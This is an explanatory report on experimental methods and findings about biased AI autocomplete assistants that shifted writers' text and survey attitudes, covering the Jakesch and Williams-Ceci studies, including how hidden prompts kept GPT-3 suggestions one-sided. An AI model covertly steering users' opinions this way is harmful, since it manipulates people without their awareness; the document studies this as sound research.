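The Solomon four-group design, named after the psychologist Richard Solomon, measures how much the baseline survey itself matters. Researchers randomly assign people to write with or without the assistant, and also randomly decide who takes the baseline survey. Everyone takes the post-task survey. Suppose a study of standardized testing produced these average answers on a 1-to-5 scale:

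| | With assistant | Without assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline survey | 3.35 | 3.05 | 0.30 |
| No baseline survey | 3.40 | 3.00 | 0.40 |

The assistant's apparent effect is 0.30 points among people who took the baseline survey and 0.40 among those who didn't. The estimated effect of the baseline survey is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10 points, which would mean that it reduced the measured shift by a quarter.

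Estimating that −0.10 accurately takes a very large sample. Comparing the two effects doubles the standard error, because each effect is estimated from only half the people and both estimates contain chance error. If a baseline shrinks the shift by a fifth, researchers are trying to detect a difference a fifth as large as the shift, with twice the standard error. They would need about (5 × 2)² = 100 times as many people as they need to detect the shift itself, or somewhat fewer if they use the baseline answers to reduce the error.

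Jordan and colleagues also randomized both the baseline and the treatment, so their data contain all four groups of a Solomon design. Their three samples, each with more than 4,000 people, gave nine tests of the experiments that compared separate groups. The effect was smaller with a baseline in all nine, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The pattern became clear when they combined the results. A Solomon study of ordinary size could easily miss such a reduction, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the baseline did not shrink the effect.

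*Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) examines a related design, in which each person receives two treatments in turn and researchers use such a test to check whether the first affects answers given after the second. Liu and Zhang subtracted 0.20 points from some of the second answers in real data, on a three-point scale, and the usual test failed to detect the change. They also proved that if researchers use the test to decide whether to combine the two rounds of answers, their confidence intervals will typically contain the true effect less often than they claim.

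Researchers running a Solomon study likewise shouldn't combine the people with and without a baseline just because the difference between them wasn't significant. They can choose their main comparison in advance, report the assistant's effect in each half of the sample, and work out how much the effect would have to shrink to change their conclusion.

### Choosing the questions

Averaging the answers to several questions about the same issue cancels out some of the random error in each one. Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. If each of k questions has reliability ρ and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average is

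kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If each question has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four questions has a reliability of (4 × 0.5) / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. The observed d equals the error-free d multiplied by the square root of the reliability. A shift that would be d = 0.30 without measurement error would appear as 0.21 with one question and 0.27 with four.

But the questions need to measure the same thing. Jakesch and colleagues also asked whether social media leads to mental health problems or addiction, and whether it contributes to the spread of false information and hate. These questions measure beliefs. Someone could read a suggestion about addiction, come to believe that social media is addictive, and still think it does more good than harm. The researchers also asked about government regulation, which a harsh critic of social media might oppose. Averaging the answers to all of these with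 the answer to the overall question would make it harder to tell whether people had changed their attitude or only learned an argument.

The answer options also affect what a study can detect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* offered four answers to its stance question, from "favor" to "oppose", and left out a neutral option because people may choose it to avoid thinking. But about a third of the control group in the 2023 social media experiment was undecided, and people who are genuinely unsure may be the easiest to influence. Without a neutral option, a person who goes from unsure to mildly in favour may give the same answer twice. A scale with a midpoint and several steps on each side is probably better for measuring attitude shifts.

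Researchers often add distractor questions, which are unrelated to the writing task. These make the study's purpose harder to guess, which reduces the risk of demand effects. Williams-Ceci and colleagues included them in the post-task survey of their first experiment, which was about standardized testing. Jordan and colleagues used questions about American football, and they recommend placing some unrelated material between the two measurements, even though the distance between them mattered little in their data. Distractors can also help check what caused a change in attitude. If people who wrote about standardized tests with an assistant shifted just as far on an unrelated issue, something other than the assistant's arguments probably caused the shift.

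The survey shouldn't repeat the assistant's phrases. Suppose the woman from the earlier example has accepted "the fairest way to compare students from different schools". If she is then asked whether tests are a fair way to compare students, she may agree because the words are familiar or because she has just written them. Asking whether schools should use standardized tests repeats less of her text. The main question in the 2023 experiment was close to the title of the discussion participants had replied to, "Is Social Media Good for Society?" Both the assisted and control groups saw that title, so the title alone can't explain the difference between them. But some people may have repeated their essay's conclusion instead of reconsidering the question.

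Rewording questions between the baseline and post-task surveys calls for care, because small changes in wording can have large effects. In one of the experiments that Jordan and colleagues repeated, some people answered a question about spending on "welfare" and others answered one about "assistance to the poor". Among people who answered only one version, support was 17 to 20 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for assistance to the poor. *GLEaN* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, reordered its questions and reworded them slightly the second time to avoid exact repetition. Reordering is fairly safe. A control group will reveal a shift from rewording that affects everyone, but it won't correct for a new phrase that happens to echo the assistant. Researchers who want to avoid repetition could write two versions of each question and randomly decide which one each person sees first.

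### Calculating the shift

Researchers who have a baseline and a control group can calculate an attitude shift in three common ways. Suppose the control group in a study of attitudes toward standardized testing averages 3.0 before writing and 3.05 afterwards, while the assistant group goes from 3.1 to 3.5. Participants were randomly assigned to the groups, so the 0.1-point gap at the start is due to chance.

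The post-task difference ignores the baseline:

post-task difference = assistant after − control after = 3.5 − 3.05 = 0.45.

This includes whatever remains of the assistant group's head start. An analyst can instead calculate each group's change score, which is its average after writing minus its average before, and compare those:

difference in change scores = (3.5 − 3.1) − (3.05 − 3.0) = 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35.

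That removes the whole head start, which is slightly too much. A person who happens to answer a point higher than someone else on one occasion will usually be less than a point higher the next time, because part of the gap was random error. The analyst can estimate how much of a gap lasts by comparing people within the same group. If those who start a point apart end up 0.7 points apart on average, the slope is 0.7. Analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, subtracts only that share of the head start:

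baseline-adjusted difference = (3.5 − 3.05) − 0.7 × (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.45 − 0.07 = 0.38.

In practice, a computer estimates the slope and the shift together by fitting the equation

answer after = a + (shift × assistant) + (slope × answer before) + error,

where "assistant" is 1 for people who had one and 0 for the control group, and a is a constant. Jordan and colleagues analysed their group comparisons in this way. The other two calculations are the same equation with the slope fixed in advance, at 0 for the post-task difference and at 1 for change scores.

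If researchers repeated a randomized study many times, all three methods would give the right answer on average, but they would vary by different amounts. When answers are equally spread out before and after, the variance of each estimate, relative to the post-task difference, depends on the correlation r between the two answers:

| Method | Relative variance | r = 0.7 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
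| Post-task difference | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Difference in change scores | 2(1 − r) | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| ANCOVA | 1 − r² | 0.51 | 0.84 |

ANCOVA is the most precise of the three methods at either correlation. When r is below 0.5, change scores are less precise than ignoring the baseline, because subtracting one noisy answer from another adds more error than it removes. The correlation could easily be that low when the baseline is a single question asked weeks earlier. Researchers should choose a method before they see the data. Otherwise, they could calculate all three results and report the 0.45.

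Random assignment matters more than the choice of formula. In the previous section's invented example, nobody's attitude changed. Those who accepted suggestions averaged 3.6 before and after writing, and those who refused averaged 2.4. With a slope of 0.7, ANCOVA would still estimate a shift of 1.2 − 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.36 points, because it treats the initial gap as partly random error when it was a real difference between supporters and opponents. Change scores would correctly give zero here, but they would be wrong if the supporters had already been growing more favourable for some other reason.

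### Why one group is not enough

Random error also causes regression to the mean, in which people who give extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. Suppose attitudes average 3.0 in the population and the slope is 0.7. People who answer 1 at the baseline will average 3.0 + 0.7 × (1 − 3.0) = 1.6 the next time, even if nothing happened in between. Some of them really are that strongly opposed, but others were having a bad day or misread the scale.

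This can mislead researchers studying whether an assistant can persuade opponents. They might recruit people who answered 1 or 2 about standardized tests, have them write with an assistant that favours the tests, and ask again. If the group averaged 1.6 at first, it would be expected to average about 2.0 afterwards even if the assistant had no effect. A control group of opponents recruited in the same way would show the same rise.

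Answers can change between two surveys even without such selection. People may think more carefully about an issue because they have to write about it, or a court ruling may change how they see the death penalty. Those who found the task annoying may drop out before the second survey. In the example above, a study with only the assistant group would report a shift of 0.40 points and could not show that 0.05 of it might have happened anyway.

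In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, the control group's attitudes did not shift between the baseline and post-task surveys, according to Dolan, so drift over those weeks is unlikely to explain the change in the assisted groups. But researchers also need to compare the two changes directly. Suppose an assistant group moves by 0.20 points, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.38, and a control group moves by 0.08, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.26. Only the assistant group's change is statistically significant. But the difference between the changes is 0.12, with an interval from about −0.13 to 0.37, so researchers can't conclude that the assistant had any effect.

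## What the experiments with biased autocomplete found

Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large experiment to test whether a biased assistant changes attitudes as well as text. They recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to a control group that wrote alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that criticized it. They did not survey participants' attitudes before the writing task.

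Both assistants used GPT-3, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers put a hidden instruction at the start of the text for the model to explain why social media was good, or why it was bad. But when a writer argued strongly for the other side, the model's suggestions began to support the writer's view. So the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which returned the suggestions to the chosen side. About a second and a half after participants paused, the suggested text appeared in grey, letter by letter, and they could accept it word by word.

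### What happened to the text

In the control group, judges found that 28 percent of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38 percent that it is bad. The rest argued both or neither. With the favourable assistant, the odds that a sentence supported social media were 2.04 times as high as in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), equivalent to a rise from 28 percent to about 44 percent. With the critical assistant, the odds that a sentence opposed it were 2.0 times as high (1.79 to 2.24), equivalent to a rise from 38 percent to about 55 percent.

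Those confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if 9,223 different people had each written one sentence, but each person wrote about six, and someone who criticizes social media in one sentence is likely to criticize it in the next. If the labels of two sentences by the same writer correlate at 0.2, the first interval should run from about 1.7 to 2.4. The effect on the text is still far too large to be due to chance.

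On average, participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, wrote 25 percent jointly with the assistant, and took 11.5 percent entirely from suggestions. About one person in four accepted nothing, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post. In the joint sentences, the writer had typically typed the opening words and accepted the rest. This fits a later estimate by Bhat and colleagues that about 31 percent of the text came from the assistant. If sentences were equally long, that estimate would mean the assistant supplied almost four fifths of the words in the joint ones.

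Accepted text could account for most of the shift. On the scale from −1 to 1, the assisted posts differed from the control group's by 0.29. Judges also rated a sample of the suggestions. They found that 86 percent of full suggested sentences supported the intended side, as did 62 percent of those that completed a sentence the writer had begun. Depending on how many of the others took the opposite side, the average stance of the suggestions was between 0.80 and 0.86 for full sentences and between 0.43 and 0.62 for completions. Suppose people accepted suggestions that were as one-sided as the ones they were shown, and the sentences they wrote alone did not change. The shift, averaged over the two assistants, would then be

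lowest estimate: 0.115 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.43 = 0.20

highest estimate: 0.115 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.62 = 0.25.

So the assistants could have produced at least two thirds of the 0.29 without affecting any sentences people wrote alone. This rough estimate may be too high. People accepted more suggestions when they agreed with the assistant, so some accepted sentences must have replaced similar ones the writer would have typed anyway. The sentences people wrote alone must then have shifted more than the estimate implies.

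### Fast and slow writers

Paid participants have an incentive to press Tab to accept suggestions because it lets them finish sooner, so Jakesch and colleagues compared people who spent different amounts of time on their posts. Assisted and unassisted posts differed by 0.38 points (interval 0.31 to 0.45) among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and by 0.20 points (0.13 to 0.27), or a d of 0.34, among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers concluded that convenience increased the effect on the text but can't fully explain it.

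The smaller effect among slow writers is partly to be expected, because accepting whole sentences saves typing. People who accept a lot therefore tend to be fast writers, and slow writers' posts tend to contain less of the assistant's text. Nobody randomly assigned people to write quickly or slowly, so the comparison can't show that taking longer protects a writer. Slow writers still showed some effect, so it wasn't confined to people rushing through the task. But someone can spend five minutes on a post and still accept a suggestion to avoid having to think of another point.

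The researchers also examined where in the post the assistants had their effect. People in the control group tended to open with two favourable sentences and end critically. Assisted posts followed much the same course but leaned further towards the assistant's side from the first sentence onwards. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence against gradual persuasion by argument, which should have made the difference grow over the course of the post. However, the first sentence could already contain text accepted from the assistant, so a steady difference in the posts could hide a gradual change in what the writers thought, particularly if they accepted fewer suggestions as they went on.

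### The smaller effect on survey answers

The assistants shifted survey answers less than they shifted the text. The effect on answers was d = 0.22 with the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 with the critical one. With groups of about 500, the confidence intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.34 and 0.07 to 0.31. Both exclude zero but include effects half as large as the estimates.

The estimated share of the change in the writing that was a change of mind depends on the units. In standard deviations, the effect was d = 0.22 on the survey answers and d = 0.5 on the text, which gives about two fifths. In points, the share is about three fifths. If the survey answers are scored −1, 0 and 1, like the sentences, the control group's answers have a standard deviation of about 0.82, because 35 percent said that social media was good for society and 33 percent said that it was not. A d of 0.22 is then a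 shift of 0.18 points, compared with 0.29 points in the text. The two fractions differ because the text scores had a smaller standard deviation, 0.58, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes d larger. The text scores were less spread out partly because many posts argued both sides and so scored near the middle.

Random error in the survey question would also shrink its d, but probably not by this much. If attitudes had really shifted as much as the text did, the question would need a reliability of about 0.17 for error alone to reduce a d of 0.5 to about 0.2. Five sixths of the variation in answers would then be noise, and even a single question about a familiar subject should be more reliable than that. More likely, much of the change in the posts was wording adoption, accompanied by a smaller attitude shift, which also fits the estimate based on accepted sentences.

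Without a baseline, we don't know how many people changed their answers. An average shift of 0.18 points could mean that 18 percent of people moved one step on the scale, or that 9 percent moved from one end to the other.

### Whether people noticed

Most participants did not object to the suggestions. When asked whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced", only 10 percent of people whose view the assistant supported said no. Among people whose view it opposed, 30 percent said no, but more than half still said yes. Only 15 percent of those whose view it opposed denied that the assistant had expertise. About 34 percent of people whose view it supported and 20 percent of those whose view it opposed said that it had inspired or changed their argument.

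Jakesch and colleagues conclude that people were often unaware of the assistant's opinion and influence, but the wording of the questions makes this harder to judge. One statement described the suggestions as both reasonable and balanced, so someone who read three sensible criticisms of social media may have agreed with it because the suggestions seemed reasonable, even if they weren't balanced. The question about influence combined "inspired" with "changed", and "thinking" with "argument", so it can't separate people who learned a new point from people who changed their minds. Those who denied any influence may also have been right about themselves, since an average shift of this size is possible even if most people's views didn't change. Separate questions about which side the suggestions favoured, and how strongly, would measure awareness better.

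### Standardized tests and four other issues

The 2023 experiment covered one topic, which the researchers had chosen partly because few people have entrenched views on it. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended the work to more divisive issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*.

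In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. According to Dolan, one group wrote alone, and another had inline suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then rated their attitude to the tests on a scale from 1 to 5. People who had written with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote alone.

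Dolan describes a baseline survey only for the second experiment, and reports the half-point result in the first as a difference from the control group. That difference is still a fair estimate of the average attitude shift, but some accounts could give the impression that the researchers watched participants in the first experiment change their minds. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, for example, reports that those who saw the biased text "shifted their positions".

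Neither Dolan nor Science News gives a standard deviation or confidence interval for the half-point difference, so its precision has to be estimated. If the three groups were about equal in size and answers had a standard deviation of 1.2, a difference of 0.45 would have an interval from about 0.30 to 0.60, and d would be a little under 0.4. With a standard deviation of 1.0, d would be 0.45, and with 1.4 it would be 0.32. All three values of d are larger than those in the 2023 experiment. But the differences are close as a share of the scale, at 11 percent in the later study (0.45 of a possible 4 points) and 9 percent in the 2023 experiment (0.18 of a possible 2). The later study also used a newer model and a different subject, so the comparison can't show that assistants had become more persuasive.

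In the second experiment, which took place weeks after its baseline survey, the researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four issues, including the death penalty and fracking. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the issue. When one participant was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Unlike the control group, participants who wrote with the assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards its position.

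Each study partly fills a gap in the other. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found shifts on several issues, but if the assistant leaned only one way on each issue, we can't tell from their data whether people are as easy to move in the other direction. Jakesch and colleagues tested both directions on one subject and found effects of similar size. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment is also too small to support strong conclusions about any single issue. If its 1,097 participants were divided evenly, there were about 274 per issue, and fewer in each group within an issue. An average shift across the four issues could reflect a large shift on fracking, which many people have rarely thought about, and almost none on the death penalty.

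### Reading suggestions without accepting them

Two results from the first experiment are hard to reconcile. The inline suggestions moved attitudes more than the static list did, which suggests that writing with the assistant changes attitudes more than just reading its arguments does. Yet Dolan reports that attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 percent of people who accepted no suggestions and only read the assistant's arguments.

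Williams-Ceci's description of the second result can be read in two ways. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the people who accepted nothing shifted when analysed separately, or that the average shift was there when the analysis included them, which would be much weaker evidence. If the 30 percent who accepted nothing had not moved at all and the others had moved 0.64 points, the average shift would still be 0.7 × 0.64 ≈ 0.45 points. Dolan and Scientific American both report the stronger claim, that the people who accepted nothing also shifted.

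Even a separate analysis would be open to the selection problem described earlier, which may have hidden part of the effect. People who refused suggestions favouring standardized tests probably included a larger share of opponents of the tests than the control group did. Suppose they would have averaged 2.8 without the assistant but averaged 3.2 after seeing its suggestions, while the control group averaged 3.0. Comparing the two groups would show a shift of 0.2, when the true shift was 0.4. But some people may have refused suggestions because they already supported the tests and had their own arguments ready, which would make the shift look too large. The baseline survey in the second experiment makes a better test possible.

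If both results hold up, they can be reconciled because reading inline suggestions differs from reading a list. A person can skim a list once and forget most of it. An inline suggestion appears when the writer pauses to think, often continues her unfinished sentence, and is replaced by another at the next pause. A writer who pauses ten times could see 240 words of argument, all connected to points she was already making. She can reject every suggestion and still write about the topics they raised. Bhat and colleagues found that people take up suggested topics in the text they type themselves.

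*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes how this could happen. Requarth argues that recognizing a bad suggestion and noticing that it has changed what seems worth thinking about are separate skills. For example, a neuroscientist who rejects an AI tool's proposed fix for her grant application may still start worrying about the problem it was meant to fix. Requarth suspects that experts are vulnerable too, and cites studies in which irrelevant numbers swayed judges and estate agents. None of those studies involved a writing assistant, and he notes that nobody has yet tracked whether scientists who use AI in their own field undergo such shifts. A change in what someone thinks about also doesn't necessarily change their position.

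The static list differed from the inline suggestions in several ways. People saw it before writing instead of during it, it did not respond to what they typed, they may have read fewer words, and they couldn't accept any of it with a key press. Any of these differences could explain why the inline suggestions had a stronger effect, so the comparison doesn't establish that co-writing itself changes attitudes. To isolate the effect of accepting text, researchers could show some writers the same inline suggestions with the Tab key disabled. If their attitudes shifted as much as those of people who could accept suggestions, timing, relevance and repetition would be enough to explain the result. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism.

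### Warnings that did not help

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither approach detectably reduced the attitude shift, which surprised the researchers.

Accounts differ on what the warnings told people. Dolan describes explicit warnings about bias. Science News compares the message to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American calls it a warning about misinformation. A writer told to check facts has no reason to discount a suggestion that is accurate but one-sided. If she is told that the assistant will argue only against the death penalty, she knows which way to correct. So if the vaguer warning failed, we still wouldn't know whether the more specific one works.

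More specific warnings did reduce persuasion in another setting. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how well a language model could talk people out of misconceptions. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A message shown beforehand that described the model as biased towards the opposing party weakened persuasion by 28 percent in its heavy version (interval 16 to 40) and 23 percent in its light version (9 to 35). The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 to 22.1 percent with the heavy version. The message had a strong effect on four topics and almost none on two others.

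The two findings may not conflict. Suppose Williams-Ceci and colleagues divided their 1,097 people evenly into four groups of about 274: a control group and three groups that used the assistant, one with no warning, one warned beforehand and one told afterwards. With a standard deviation of 1.2 and a baseline that correlates at 0.7 with the later answers, the difference between the warned and unwarned groups would have a margin of error of about 0.14 points. If the attitude shift was 0.45 points, a warning that removed a quarter of it would make a difference of 0.11 points. The experiment could easily have missed that, but it would probably have detected a warning that removed most of the shift.

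Warnings may also work less well with autocomplete. People can easily treat a model that argues openly for a position as a partisan source, but a suggestion that completes their own sentence has no obvious speaker to distrust. Even the heavy message left almost three quarters of the model's persuasive effect intact. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning alongside each biased suggestion. That would be a reasonable next test, especially if the warning named the side the suggestion favoured.

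### How far the results extend

Both studies used assistants built to be one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to find out whether a language model could affect opinions at all. Ordinary products may be less biased, and their hidden instructions are unlikely to steer a sceptical writer back to the same side after every sentence. In the researchers' own trials, GPT-3's suggestions tended to match the position of a writer who argued firmly, so a product without such instructions might often reinforce people's existing views. Neither study varied the strength of the bias, so we can't safely assume that a tenth of the bias would have a tenth of the effect, or any measurable effect.

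Experiments with ordinary models have so far provided more evidence about text than about attitudes. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays. Writers' own views might shift to match their text, becoming more extreme or less certain, but neither experiment tested this.

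The participants also differed from many of the people who use these tools. In the 2023 experiment, six in ten leaned liberal and 57 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. They earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and they wrote their replies on a mock-up of a Reddit page, where no real person would answer. Someone writing to a friend or a local newspaper has more reason to check that the text reflects her views, and may refuse more suggestions. She may also use the assistant every day, and Jakesch and colleagues argue that a single session could therefore underestimate the influence of even a weakly biased product. But people might equally learn to ignore suggestions they see all the time.

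The experiments measured answers on a survey scale, so they don't establish larger claims about society, such as effects on elections. Naaman told Science News that to change the outcome of an election, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania." But someone who moves from 3 to 3.5 on voting rights for felons may still vote the same way. Campaigns, friends and news also push voters in different directions.

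The evidence on attitudes comes from overlapping teams. Four of the five people behind the 2023 experiment (Jakesch, Bhat, Zalmanson and Naaman) also worked on the 2026 one. The newer study replicates the earlier one in that it found a similar effect with new participants, other issues and different models. But habits the two teams share, such as how they word questions or build the writing task, could have affected both results. *Reactive Writers* doesn't independently test the attitude shift, because it reuses logs from the 2023 experiment. Outsiders can check the analysis of that experiment using its public data and code, but an independent team would need to run a new experiment to check the effect.

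Neither team surveyed participants again after the session, so the studies could measure an attitude shift but not durable attitude change. When discussing possible harm to participants, Jakesch and colleagues described the shift in their experiment as "likely transient", but they had no later measurements to support this. They did contact people again, and 1,469 completed a short follow-up task that explained the experiment, linked to a balanced overview of the arguments about social media and asked for comments. A later survey of those people would also have measured the effect of the explanation.

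## When a changed survey answer is not a changed attitude

If the assistant raises the woman's answer about standardized tests from 3 to 4, researchers will record an attitude shift, even though her opinion of the tests may not have changed. She may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly, which is called a demand effect. She may have wanted her answer to match her post. The arguments for tests may have been fresh in her mind while the ones against were hard to recall. She may have learned something from a suggestion. Or she may have come up with her own reasons for what the assistant proposed and been convinced by them, which psychologists call self-persuasion.

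These explanations make different predictions, so researchers can test them:

| What moved the answer | What to expect if so |
|---|---|
| Demand effect | The shift shrinks when the survey seems unrelated to the writing study |
| Matching one's own text | The shift shrinks on questions that don't resemble the text, or when nobody could compare the two |
| One side's arguments fresh in mind | The shift shrinks once people have recalled the other side's arguments |
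| New information | People who read the same arguments without writing shift about as much |
| Self-persuasion | People who add their own reasons shift more than people who only accept text |

Several of these can happen at once, so a test is more likely to show how much of a shift one of them explains than to rule out the rest.

### Guessing what the researchers want

To guard against demand effects in the 2023 social media experiment, Jakesch and colleagues did not ask the main attitude question right after the writing task, and they asked participants what they thought the study was about. Most said it was about people's views of social media or their use of writing assistants. About 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

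The 14 percent who guessed the study's purpose probably didn't produce the whole shift. Answers were scored −1, 0 or 1, and the control group averaged about 0.02. If all the guessers would otherwise have answered like the control group but instead chose the most favourable answer, the average would have risen by 0.14 × 0.98, or about 0.14 points. The favourable assistant raised it by about 0.18. The margin is narrow, but assuming that every guesser chose the most favourable answer is extreme. A bigger worry is that people can sense which answer would be welcome without being able to say what the study is about.

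Participants might also have gone along with the assistant out of politeness, as they might with a human co-author. Jakesch and colleagues, who had presented the assistant as a tool rather than a character, found little sign of this in participants' comments.

Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs from political science with more than 12,000 participants and told randomly chosen participants what the researchers expected to find. This information did not change the treatment effects, and even paying people to respond as expected did not consistently produce a demand effect. People seem to be bad at giving researchers the result they want, which makes a large demand effect in an online writing study less likely. But several minutes with an assistant that keeps arguing for one side may reveal more about what the researchers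 expect than a typical survey experiment does.

Repeating this test in a writing study is awkward because telling participants that the researchers expect the assistant to pull people towards its side also warns them about its bias. The warnings tried so far did not detectably reduce the shift, but a new one might, and that reduction could offset a demand effect and hide it.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, offer a way round this, which is to push people in both directions. After the writing task, researchers could tell a random half of each group that they expect participants to favour standardized tests, and tell the other half that they expect participants to oppose them, without mentioning the assistant. Suppose the average answers were:

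| | Told "favour" | Told "oppose" |
|---|---|---|
| With assistant | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Without assistant | 3.05 | 2.95 |

The smallest effect consistent with these answers is 3.35 − 3.05 = 0.30 points, and the largest is 3.45 − 2.95 = 0.50. If participants' own guesses influence them no more than these statements do, the shift without any demand effect is between 0.30 and 0.50 points.

In 11 standard tasks, De Quidt and colleagues estimated bounds on demand effects averaging 0.13 standard deviations. That is small, but the shifts in the 2023 experiment were only about 0.2. A demand effect that raised everyone's answers equally would cancel out in a comparison of the groups. But the assisted group may take the suggestions as a hint about which answer to give, and the control group gets no such hint.

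### Paid to call a dull task interesting

Psychologists have studied since the 1950s how saying something can change what a person thinks. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that three of their theories (cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning) could each explain the 2026 results. Williams-Ceci described cognitive dissonance as people "consciously" adjusting the attitude they report to fit what they wrote. That is closer to wanting to look consistent than to the original theory, in which the private opinion changes too.

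The classic experiment on dissonance is by Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*. Male students at Stanford spent half an hour putting spools on a tray and emptying it, then another half hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant, who was actually working for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group did the tasks without telling anyone they were enjoyable. Each student then rated the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to 5 (extremely interesting). The control group averaged −0.45, the $20 group −0.05 and the $1 group 1.35.

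Festinger's theory is that thoughts which don't fit together create a pressure to change one of them. A student who found the tasks dull and has just called them fun can reduce the conflict by deciding that they weren't so bad. A large payment gives him another reason for what he said, so he has less need to change his mind. If D is the sum of the thoughts that conflict with what he said, and C is the sum of those that fit with it, the amount of dissonance depends on

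D / (D + C).

With D = 4 and C = 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a larger payment raises C to 12, the ratio falls to 0.25. The theory therefore predicts the most attitude change when the payment is just enough to get him to say it. Someone answering to please the people who paid him would have had more reason to do so for $20.

The result is imprecise because each group had only 20 students. The $1 group and the control group differed by a d of about 0.8, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.4. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded 11 of their 71 participants, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group, because they had become suspicious, refused the money or told the truth. Students who wouldn't call the tasks fun probably disliked them more than the others did, so dropping them may have raised the average. If the seven had rated the tasks as the control group did, the $1 group's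 average would fall from 1.35 to about 0.88, still well above the control group's. Researchers who drop people for refusing an assistant's suggestions create the same problem.

The experiment is also a good model for hiding the purpose of a survey. In the first week of the course, the instructor had told students that the psychology department would be interviewing people who had taken part in experiments, to improve the experiments. The ratings came from one of these interviews, and the interviewer didn't know which group each student was in. Researchers studying AI assistants could list the attitude survey as a separate study by another team. If they run it a day later, though, a smaller shift could mean either that the disguise worked or that the arguments' effect had faded. They can separate the two by surveying everyone after the same delay and telling a random half that the two studies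 are connected. They would need to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

Greenwald and Ronis (1978) describe later, narrower versions of dissonance theory, in which dissonance arises only when a person feels responsible for an undesired consequence. This makes dissonance hard to distinguish from defending one's self-image. Under these versions, writing on a mock-up of Reddit should create little dissonance, since no real reader will be misled.

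The evidence for dissonance has also weakened. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) had 4,898 people in 39 laboratories write essays. Some wrote against their own view after being reminded that they were free to refuse, and others did so without being given a choice. Dissonance theory predicts that the first group will change more, because they can't blame the researchers for what they wrote. The two groups' attitudes did not differ significantly, but both ended up closer to the position they had argued for than people who wrote a neutral essay did. So writing one side of an argument appears to change survey answers, but dissonance may not be the reason.

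### Working out an attitude from one's own words

Daryl Bem thought that the $1 students needn't have felt any conflict, and he set out his account most fully in *Self-Perception Theory* (1972). He argued that when people without firm attitudes infer them from their own behaviour, they take the circumstances into account, much as an outsider would. An outsider who hears a man call a task fun for $1 will suppose he meant it, but will suspect that a man paid $20 said it for the money. In 1967 Bem had people listen to a description of one of Festinger and Carlsmith's participants and guess how he had rated the tasks. Their guesses were highest for the man paid $1, as the real ratings had been.

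Both theories explain the 1959 result, but they apply best to different writers. In *Dissonance and Self-Perception*, Fazio, Zanna and Cooper (1977) had some students write in support of a position more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, and others in support of a position they rejected. Attitudes moved in both groups. Giving some students a different explanation for any tension they felt, the booth they were sitting in, removed the change only among those who had argued for a position they rejected. Discomfort therefore seems to matter when people write something they disagree with, while self-perception better explains why they move towards positions they already find acceptable.

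Most people who accept an assistant's suggestions are probably in that situation, because writers mainly accept what they broadly agree with. Bhat and colleagues also found in interviews that writers felt in full control of their texts, since they could always edit them. A writer who feels in control has little reason to discount her own post as evidence of what she thinks.

Researchers could test whether writers infer their attitudes from their posts by showing a random half of them their finished posts just before the survey, with the text they accepted from the assistant highlighted. If they do, a reminder that the assistant wrote the strongest sentence should reduce the shift in their answers. If the sentence taught them something, the reminder should make little difference. Highlighting could also make people suspicious of the study, so the other half should see their posts with something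 harmless highlighted, such as the longest sentence.

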